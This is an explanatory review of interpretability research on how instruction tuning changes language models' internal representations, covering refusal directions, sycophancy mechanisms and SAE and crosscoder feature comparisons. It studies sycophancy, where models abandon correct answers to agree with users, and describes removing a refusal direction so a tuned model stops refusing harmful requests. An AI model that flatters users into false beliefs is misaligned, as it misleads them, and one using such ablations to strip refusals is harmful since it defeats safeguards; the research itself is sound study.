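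All six models were tuned, so these results don't show what the base models had. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compare base and tuned models for refusals caused by a lack of knowledge. They used sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 to find features that fire on names the base model doesn't know. One feature responded to invented or obscure players, films, songs and cities. When they added its direction to the activations of the tuned 2-billion-parameter model, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the direction, refusals about unknown entities became much rarer.

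The push was about twice the length of the activations, large enough that it might disrupt a model in many ways, so Ferrando and colleagues compared it with equally strong pushes along ten random features. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B but followed a similar pattern.

In the base model, the same direction interferes with recall by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network. Google explicitly trained the tuned model to admit ignorance, which the base model has no particular tendency to do. Tuning appears to have linked an existing signal for unfamiliar names with a new response. This is one of the clearest cases of reuse in the literature on refusal.

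### A new direction or a new link

Safety refusal could have developed in a similar way. The model would keep the representation of harm it learned in pretraining, and tuning would reliably connect that representation to refusing. The direction for refusing might already exist before tuning, or tuning might create it.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, at least part of the refusal direction existed before tuning, because suppressing the tuned model's direction also stops the base model's refusals. In these two models, tuning mostly added a stronger and more reliable link from harm to refusal. The poor transfer from base to tuned Gemma is compatible with this if the base model's contrast between harmful and harmless requests is largely a difference in topic. LLaMA 1 7B seems to have gained both a new link and new directions for a different kind of refusal. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is inconclusive.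 Its refusal results are the most quoted evidence for a new direction, but the base model's refusal behaviour is weak, and the comparison also involves different token positions and prompt formats.

Even the link between harm and refusal may not be entirely new. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo-3-7B base model 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts written in similar language, and changed only the first few tokens of its answers. An apologetic opening made it refuse both safe and unsafe requests. An opening associated with careful reasoning brought it closer to the tuned models, which refuse mainly unsafe requests, and only 0.2% of its answers to unsafe prompts then contained harmful content. The weights did not change, so the base model could already connect harm with refusal when given a suitable opening. However,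 its training data included many synthetic reasoning traces, and an older base model might not behave like this.

A better test for Llama 3.1 would use only harmful requests. Out of 500, a base model that refuses 21% would decline about 105. The difference in means between those and the requests it answers would reflect topic much less than the usual contrast does, especially if researchers matched the two groups by subject. They could then add this direction to the Instruct model. If it caused refusals there, the tuned model would have inherited the direction, and the score of 0.08 would reflect a poor estimate. If it failed despite high split-half agreement, the case for a new direction would be much stronger. Researchers could also test the claim by trying to rebuild the tuned direction from a few base-model features, and comparing harmfulness directions across the public OLMo checkpoints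 could help show when the change happened.

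## Agreeing with the user: amplified or newly learned?

Pretraining text contains far more agreement than refusal, such as forum replies that side with the original poster and stories in which characters give in to each other. A direction for agreeing with the user therefore seems more likely than a refusal direction to exist before tuning. The evidence mostly supports this for cases where the user names a wrong answer and the model adopts it. Other kinds of agreement seem to rely on partly different mechanisms.

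### An early comparison in Llama 2

Panickssery (2023), in *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, used multiple-choice questions in which one option displays a behaviour such as sycophancy, agreeableness or power-seeking. Panickssery ran each question through Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat twice, once with each answer filled in, and averaged the difference in activations at the answer token. This gave a vector for each behaviour, layer and model.

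The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors starts near 1 in the first layers and then falls. For some behaviours it rises back to about 0.9 around layer 11, then falls again. From that layer on, the vectors also change less from one layer to the next. Panickssery hypothesizes that the model has by then extracted the information needed to represent the abstract concept.

A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, close to the 24° turn that Tsatsos found for unsafe requests in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that angle may be noise. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the same method on newer models and computed two sycophancy directions in each model, from separate sets of questions. The two directions had cosines of only 0.89 to 0.96. Panickssery used the same questions for each model, which should make the vectors agree more closely than that, so part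 of the 26° could still be a real difference between the models.

The values near 1 in the first layers mean little. The two versions of a question differ only in the answer letter. Early activations mostly represent that letter, and its embedding is nearly the same in base and chat models. Yang and colleagues made "A" the sycophantic answer in exactly half of their questions to keep the letter out of the direction.

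Panickssery described the work as a rough write-up of one day's experiment. It didn't test whether the base model's vector would make the chat model more sycophantic.

### The heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looks for causes instead of comparing directions. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice science questions, with and without a sentence in which the user names a wrong answer. They kept the questions where that sentence changed a correct answer. Then they patched activations, one at a time, from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it. They measured each patch's effect as the fraction of the logit shift towards the user's answer that it undid.

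Replacing the residual stream at the last token starts to restore the correct answer around layer 12. In a control with no user opinion, the researchers swapped the letters of two answers, and the same replacement had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry out both steps. Some early heads bring in the user's opinion, and some late heads retrieve the answer. Replacing the outputs of four early heads cut the share of these questions on which the model followed the user from 100% to 13.5%. The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. Copying their output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much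 as copying a late head's output did.

#### The same heads in the base model

The researchers then repeated the experiment on the base model. A model learns in post-training that "I" means the user, so for both models they replaced their usual sentence, "I believe the answer is (B)", with "The answer is (B)".

Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base and tuned models. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The strongest late heads had an average effect of about 0.12 before and after tuning. Tuning thus strengthened the early heads, which carry the opinion, and left the late heads, which retrieve the answer, almost unchanged.

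Choosing the ten heads for their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the increase, since some of them will be on the list partly by luck. But this selection doesn't fully explain the doubling, because the effects also vary about twice as much in the tuned model when all the early heads are included. Across these heads, the effects in the two models have a correlation of 0.68, and regressing tuned on base effects gives a slope of 1.33. A regression slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the ratio of tuned to base is $1.33/0.68\approx1.96$. For the late heads, it is $1.01/0.96\approx1.05$.

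The doubling is in each head's share, though, because each effect is measured as a fraction of that model's own shift. It doesn't show that the tuned model gives way to the user more often. In the base model, more of the opinion's influence presumably passes through components other than these heads.

The changed wording also makes copying a possible explanation. The prompt states "The answer is (B)" and then ends with "The answer is (", which makes any language model likely to repeat the letter. The researchers showed that the tuned model's opinion heads are not standard copying heads, and that most of them also respond when the user describes an answer without using any of its words. The same checks on the base model would show whether its heads respond to an opinion or just to a repeated phrase.

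Even if the early heads respond to an opinion, patching can't show whether they write a stronger signal after tuning or later layers respond more to the same signal, because it measures only a head's effect on the output.

#### An old signal with a new effect

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for a changed effect. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that represent whether a text addresses someone, as a reply does, unlike an encyclopedia entry. Base and tuned models were about equally good at identifying who is being addressed in a conversation.

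They then added one such feature, taken from the base model, to the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On two yes-or-no style tasks, this raised the logit of the sycophantic answer relative to the alternative by 1.3 to 5.2 in the tuned models, but changed it by only −0.09 to 0.10 in the base models. The base models already had a signal that someone is listening, and tuning seems to have linked it to agreeing with that person.

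One of the tasks is to judge whether the writer of a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong. Base models can be poor subjects for this task. Yang and colleagues found that they gave almost the same verdict on every such post, and steering can't reveal a link to a judgement that a model isn't making.

### A direction for giving way under pushback

Users can also express doubt without proposing an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* finds that this question and a stated opinion involve largely different heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only four of the ten strongest early heads for the question are the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others represent the model's original, correct answer and appear to suppress it.

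In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction for this behaviour in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, five from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Llama 3.1 and 3.2. All eight were instruction-tuned, so the study has no base model for comparison and can't show whether tuning created any direction it found.

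The models answered trivia questions, and then the user objected with plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, distress or a claim that other people disagreed. On some questions, the model gave way to one objection but not another. For these questions, Aamir and Bin Adil averaged the difference between the activations just before the two kinds of reply. They had decided in advance that a usable direction must reach an AUC of 0.70 on questions left out of the fit and beat directions computed from shuffled labels by a set margin.

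No model below 7 billion parameters reached 0.70. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.778, Qwen2.5 14B 0.720 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.710. To check the method, the researchers also fitted a direction that separates prompts with pushback from prompts without it. This direction scored 1.000 in every model.

They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer in three of the models and counted how often these models still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after pushback.

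| Model | AUC of direction | Threshold from shuffled labels | Change in correct answers reversed, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

When the direction was removed from Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct answers the model reversed fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so the direction accounts for about a quarter of the behaviour. The control was the weaker direction in a different, smaller model. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5 7B would better test whether any similar disturbance has the same effect.

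#### Decodable but not causal

Removing the direction found in Qwen2.5 1.5B had no detectable effect, even though the direction beat the shuffled-label baseline. A study that ran only the shuffled-label test could have reported it as a capitulation direction. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction predicts the behaviour, rather than its statistical significance, indicates whether it has a causal role.

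Three models are too few to establish the first half of that conclusion. The interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes −4.8, so removing its direction could have had as large an effect as in the 7-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B is the more convincing case, because its interval excludes an effect that large even though its direction met both requirements.

A direction can predict an outcome without causing it if it represents something that only correlates with the outcome. Suppose a model gives in more often when the user expresses plain doubt than when the user expresses distress. A direction that represents the user's tone would then predict whether the model gives in, even if the direction had no effect on that outcome.

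The user's tone could have confounded these results, because each question had only one exchange per type of pushback. Whenever a model gave way once and held firm once on the same question, the two exchanges also differed in tone. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer passed a test for predicting capitulation, although heads at that depth can reflect little more than the words of the prompt. However, directions fitted separately for each type of pushback had positive cosines with each other, from 0.10 to 0.50 in that model, so tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

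Conversely, removing a direction can fail to reveal its causal role when the model carries the same information elsewhere.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares several difference-in-means directions for capitulation. The one that steered the behaviour best came from an SFT checkpoint alone, and it worked better than a direction built from the difference between SFT and DPO checkpoints. Preference training was therefore not needed to create the direction, but SFT may have been, since the base model was not tested.

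#### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil also document five choices that changed their results. Most of these choices would matter at least as much when comparing base and tuned models.

- **Numerical precision.** Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the outcome of about one exchange in ten, with the same model and prompts. A five-point difference between two models could come from rounding if a researcher ran them at different precisions.
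- **Withdrawn answers.** A model that drops its answer without giving another hasn't adopted a wrong one. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, plain doubt reversed more correct answers than distress did. When the researchers counted withdrawn answers as well, distress appeared to do more damage, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Base models often produce vague or incoherent replies, so this choice could easily distort their scores.
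- **The wording of the pushback.** When the user's message didn't ask the model to reconsider, the model sometimes objected to the message itself. Told that its friends disagreed, for example, it might reply that it has no friends. Depending on the model, such replies made up 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals.
- **The software.** Llama 3.1 8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of exchanges when run with the software that allows researchers to edit activations, and in under 1% with ordinary software. The loops were equally common with and without the direction, so they don't explain the null result. They do mean that the model in that test was behaving abnormally.
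- **Significance thresholds.** The rule for beating shuffled labels, a score two standard deviations above their mean, worked badly for single attention heads because a few shuffled scores were extreme. The best head in Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.840. This beat the 95th percentile of the best shuffled scores across all 784 heads, which was 0.821, but failed the head's own threshold of 0.924.

### Several kinds of sycophancy

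*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes that sycophancy has at least three modes: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. The researchers gave the tuned Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a system prompt describing either a personality that fit one of these modes or a neutral one. They isolated each mode by subtracting the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under that mode's prompt for the same situation.

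From layer 14, the earliest layer examined, a linear classifier identified the mode perfectly. A language model that judged only the written replies, and chose among five personalities, was right 57.8% of the time. However, each mode had its own system prompt, so the activations the classifier used could reflect the prompt's wording. In a version without personality prompts, where only the situation suggested a mode, the classifier's accuracy was still 96.7%, but the texts of the situations also differed, so wording could explain this result too.

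The three modes also share a dominant direction and differ mainly along weaker ones. Some of this overlap follows from the subtraction. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for what two personality prompts add to the activation and $b$ for what the neutral prompt adds. If these are perpendicular and equally long, the two modes should have nothing in common. Yet the measured differences, $p_1-b$ and $p_2-b$, have a cosine of

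$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2}=0.5,$$

where $\lVert p\rVert$ is the common length of $p_1$ and $p_2$, because both contain $-b$. Running the same analysis on personalities unrelated to agreement would show how much of the shared direction belongs to sycophancy.

Adding a mode's eight main directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing these directions had very little effect. The highest score was 0.063, on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of erasing the whole layer. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same behaviour, so a failed removal, like the one in Llama 3.1 8B, is weaker evidence against a causal role than it first appears.

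The modes also share attention heads. Of the 96 heads that Jain and colleagues list, 26 mattered more for warmth than for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance, and none was specific to either of those two modes.

These findings weaken the idea of a single compliance direction, even for sycophancy alone. A steering vector computed from mixed examples would capture what the modes share, which could explain why one vector can raise or lower agreement in general, even if the model doesn't use a single variable to decide whether to agree. The difference between the heads for stated opinions and those for bare doubt is stronger evidence against a single variable, because it doesn't depend on personality prompts.

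Behaviour also points away from a single direction. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B before and after all its post-training. The rate at which rebuttals turned its correct answers into wrong ones fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, while its agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 71.6% to 93.5%. If tuning had only strengthened one direction behind both behaviours, both figures should have risen. (The base model's figures are less certain, because it gave many malformed replies.)

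### How preference training can amplify agreement

Shapira and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the KL-regularised optimum, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w=e^{r/\beta}$ be the weight, with a small $\beta$ again meaning strong optimisation. Averaging over the starting model's answers, the probability of agreement after training is $\mathbb{E}[Aw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Subtracting the starting probability $p=\mathbb{E}[A]$ gives

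$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Aw]-\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1>m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never agrees, so a moderate difference in weights then changes little.

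When optimisation is weak, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When it is strong, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. With $\beta=10$, $m_1$ is 1.06 and $m_0$ is 1.11, so agreement becomes slightly rarer. With $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 15.7 and $m_0$ is 2.7, so the odds of agreeing rise almost sixfold.

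The rewards come from people's comparisons of answers. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons with any correction, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. But agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. If one agreeing answer in ten loses 99% of its comparisons and the others win 60%, agreeing answers win 54% overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower.

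Labellers may favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

To see how common the bias is, they took a set of prompts that each contained a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and rarer on the rest.

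#### How much there is to amplify

Since the reward favours correction on most of these prompts, the theory doesn't predict that preference training always increases sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families at each stage of training on three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data lay further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. This is the kind of bias the theory requires, but it didn't change behaviour much.

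SFT could itself pass on the effects of earlier preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already been trained this way.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, trace the behaviour back further, through 741 checkpoints of 30 models. They wrote an initial moral verdict into the conversation on the model's behalf and measured how often the model dropped it when the user disagreed. Most models already yielded to the user before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion from the user raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 0.59 after 2,000 steps of the next stage, in which the developers introduced instruction data. Across models, post-training then raised or lowered this effect by a median of 0.11.

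Post-training had a larger effect on which questions made a model give in to the user. For models that went through SFT, the base model's pattern was a poor predictor of the final model's, and models tuned separately from the same base gave in on different questions. A model can therefore inherit its overall tendency to give in from the base model and still learn in post-training when to do so.

#### Why amplification fits either account

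The theory, like the KL-regularised optimum it starts from, describes the probabilities of answers but not what changes inside the network. Preference training could make agreement more common by strengthening the signal from the early opinion heads, making later layers respond more to that signal, or adding a direction that the starting model never used.

"Amplified" therefore means different things in the two lines of research. In the theory, it means that an answer the starting model sometimes gave becomes more common, even if the cause is an entirely new direction. In the head comparison, it means that components that already carried the user's opinion have a larger effect after tuning. This is direct evidence that tuning reused existing components in Llama 3.1 8B, at least for opinions that name an answer. But the comparison covers all of Meta's post-training, so it doesn't show that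 preference training was responsible.

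## Whether tuned models are built from old features

The tests for truth, refusal and agreement each start from a behaviour the researcher picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a broader comparison, because the dictionary of features it learns covers much of what a model represents in ordinary text. One method is to test whether a dictionary learned from the base model also describes the tuned model's activations. If it does, tuning may have changed only when and how strongly old features fire. Another is to train one dictionary on both models and look for features that only the tuned model uses. The first method has tended to show that tuning reuses old features and the second that it adds new ones, but each is biased towards that result.

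### A base dictionary applied to a tuned model

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$, a common type computes

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights and the offsets $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$. To test transfer, a researcher trains the SAE on the base model, freezes it, and feeds it activations from the tuned model. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

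In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the base and tuned versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on each of three layers per base model, using two billion tokens of web text and allowing 100 active features at a time. Switching from web text to chat conversations, still with the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the tuned model's activations on those conversations added only 2% to 3%. In total, the base dictionaries did 7% to 8% worse on the tuned models' chat activations than on the base models' web text activations, and about 9% worse than dictionaries trained directly on the tuned models.

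Most of the loss therefore comes from unfamiliar text rather than tuning. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost almost nothing at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, an explanation consistent with how readily those base models answer questions.

A base dictionary would also transfer well if tuning had barely changed the activations. To rule this out, the researchers ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. Depending on the layer, these made up about 13% to 17% of tokens. On them, they computed two ratios:

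$$\text{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{tuned}}-\hat x_{\text{tuned}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{tuned}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},\qquad \text{IR}=\frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{tuned}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{tuned}}|}.$$

The explained ratio (ER) compares the dictionary's error on the tuned activation with the distance between the two models' activations. The intersection ratio (IR) is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, an IR of 0.1 means they share about 18, and an IR of 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which existing features activate, and they call this feature drift.

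The explained ratio is weak support for that conclusion. If two activations have equal length and a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length. Any dictionary whose squared reconstruction error is at most 20% of that squared length will then have a ratio below 1, whatever tuning did. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 is also compatible with tuning having added something new. A component that the dictionary can't represent would appear as reconstruction error, and it could account for up to 30% to 70% of the squared difference between the models. Some of that error is surely the dictionary's ordinary imprecision, and measuring the dictionary's error on the base activations at the same tokens would show how much.

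The low overlap also needs a baseline. A small change in an activation can replace the hundredth feature in the top 100 with a near-duplicate. Adding a random vector of the same length as the real change would show how much turnover to expect from a change of that size alone.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The refusal test in the same study is more informative because it measures how much of one specific direction the old features can supply. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction in the tuned Gemma 2 2B as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, at the end of the chat template in layer 15. They then looked for features in the base dictionary that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and ranked them once by their activity in the tuned model and once by their activity in the base model. From each ranking,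 they took the top features and found the combination with non-negative weights that came closest to the refusal direction.

| Number of base-dictionary features | Cosine, chosen from tuned activations | Squared | Cosine, chosen from base activations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 | 1% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 | 12% |

Only five features appear in both lists of 64. Harmful requests therefore activate largely different features in the two models, as feature drift predicts.

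But a cosine of 0.51 leaves most of the direction unaccounted for. In a least-squares fit of this kind, the leftover part is perpendicular to the fitted part, so the fraction of squared length that the fit misses is

$$1-0.51^2\approx0.74.$$

The reported reconstruction error, 0.738, agrees. The 26% that the features do supply is well above chance. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would span about 2.8% of a random target. (Covariance-matched random directions would probably score higher.)

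The rebuilt direction still affects refusal. When the researchers removed it from the tuned model's activations, the share of safe replies to 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, the same as when they removed the true refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless instructions. The direction built from the other list had much weaker effects. Removing it left about 70% of replies safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

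A direction can miss 74% of the target and still have these effects. One possible explanation is that the old features contain the part that produces them, while much of the missing part may represent the topic of harmful requests instead of refusal.

The other reason is purely geometric. Suppose harmful requests shift the activation by a distance of 1 along the refusal direction. Removing any direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction takes away 26% of that shift, while a cosine of 0.34 takes away only 12%. Likewise, the least-squares fit is only 0.51 times as long as the true vector, so adding it pushes the activation 26% as far along the refusal direction. If refusal has a threshold between 12% and 26%, the first rebuilt direction will work and the second will fail, even if their other components have no effect. A good control would be a vector with the same length and the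 same cosine of 0.51, but with a random component orthogonal to the refusal direction. If it also stopped refusals, the intervention would not be evidence that the old features are special. Galichin and colleagues report no such control.

The missing 74% isn't necessarily new either. The fit was still improving between 32 and 64 features, so many weaker old features might account for more of it. Sampling error accounts for some of it. The dictionary was trained only on web text, where harmful requests to an assistant are rare, so it may also lack concepts that the base model has. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda in which base-model dictionaries trained on chat data could approximate the refusal direction. The researchers also read the base model's activations at a different position, a newline after the instruction. This is a problem for the list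 of features chosen from the base model, as it was for the comparisons of refusal directions.

The refusal test therefore supports partial reuse. Features from the base model make up a measurable part of the tuned model's refusal direction, and tuning changed how they respond to harmful requests. The test doesn't support the stronger claim that tuning formed no new representation, because three-quarters of the direction remains unexplained.

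### One dictionary for two models

A researcher looking for new features needs a dictionary that could contain them. In preliminary work at Anthropic in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model before fine-tuning, then continued training it on the fine-tuned model to track how each feature changed. The same year, Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which is trained on both models from the start.

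A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and produces a single set of feature activities $f_j(x)$. Each feature has two directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b_{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h_{\text{tuned}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b_{\text{tuned}}.$$

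Training rewards accurate reconstruction of both activations with few active features. Because the activities are shared, any difference between the models has to appear in the directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. The relative norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

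The value is 0.5 when the base and tuned directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction is missing, and 0 when the tuned direction is missing. If the base direction is half as long as the tuned one, the value is 0.75.

In the 2024 work, most features fell into three groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Those near 1, the chat-only features, had no direction in the base model, so the natural hypothesis was that tuning had introduced them.

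### How training can invent a new feature

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that the training objective can produce chat-only features from concepts that both models have. The original crosscoder kept its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its activity multiplied by the sum of its two directions' lengths:

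$$\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big).$$

This penalty causes two errors. The first, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Take a concept that contributes a vector of length $a$ to one model's activation whenever it is present, and let $c$ be the length of the crosscoder's version. For that model, the crosscoder minimises $(a-c)^2+\lambda c$. The minimum is at

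$$c=\max\!\left(0,\;a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$, a concept with length 2 in the tuned model and 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed with lengths 1.5 and 0. Its relative norm is therefore 1, so the crosscoder classifies it as a new, chat-only direction, although tuning only strengthened a concept that the base model already represents at a fifth of the strength.

The second error, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for two descriptions of a shared concept. The penalty is $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert)$ for one feature with two directions, and $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+f\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert$ for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together. The crosscoder can therefore split one old concept into a "lost" feature and a "new" one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only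 and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both errors, they checked whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations after all. They called the method Latent Scaling. It finds the multiple of the feature's tuned direction that best fits the base activations,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

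and divides it by the same quantity for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is absent from the base model on those texts, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors shows which of the two faults occurred. After shrinkage, the missing concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error. After decoupling, other features have already included it in the reconstruction.

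An L1 crosscoder trained on layer 13 of the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test.

#### The correction and what remained

Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active on average across a batch of text. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions to zero and discourages splitting, because two features take two of the limited places where one would do. The new crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed the test.

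Many of these features were easy to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. Others responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for a summary or for an answer of a particular length.

These features also affected what the model wrote. The researchers took the base model's activation, added the tuned-model contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the tuned model's later layers. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified tuned model. They also split the 3,176 highest-scoring features in half by relative norm. Over the second to tenth tokens of the answer, adding the half with higher norms closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Adding all features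 in the dictionary closed 78% over those tokens but only 59% over whole answers. The crosscoder's reconstruction errors accounted for slightly more of the whole-answer difference than its features did, so the dictionary still doesn't capture a large part of what separates the two models.

The correction doesn't establish that the remaining features are new directions. A crosscoder can't distinguish a direction that tuning created from an old direction that now fires on different texts, which Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation. Suppose the base model has a direction for reluctance, which fires when a character in a story declines an invitation. After tuning, the same direction also fires at the end of harmful requests. Only the tuned model uses it on those requests, so the crosscoder would learn a feature whose base direction is zero. Latent Scaling would also classify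 this feature as chat-only, because it tests only texts where the feature fires, even though the base model uses an identical direction elsewhere.

Feature drift and chat-only features can therefore be two descriptions of the same change. Both studies examined nearby layers of Gemma 2 2B, and both found features involved in refusal that respond differently in the tuned model. A researcher could test whether these are the same features by comparing the direction of each chat-only refusal feature with the feature directions in a dictionary trained on the base model. A cosine similarity near 1 would indicate that tuning gave an existing direction a new role.

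### Opposite biases

A dictionary trained on the base model contains only features from before tuning. If tuning creates a new direction, the dictionary can only approximate it with these old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. An overcomplete dictionary makes the approximation easier. A study that looks only at active features will therefore always find reuse and miss any evidence against it in the reconstruction error, which few researchers examine.

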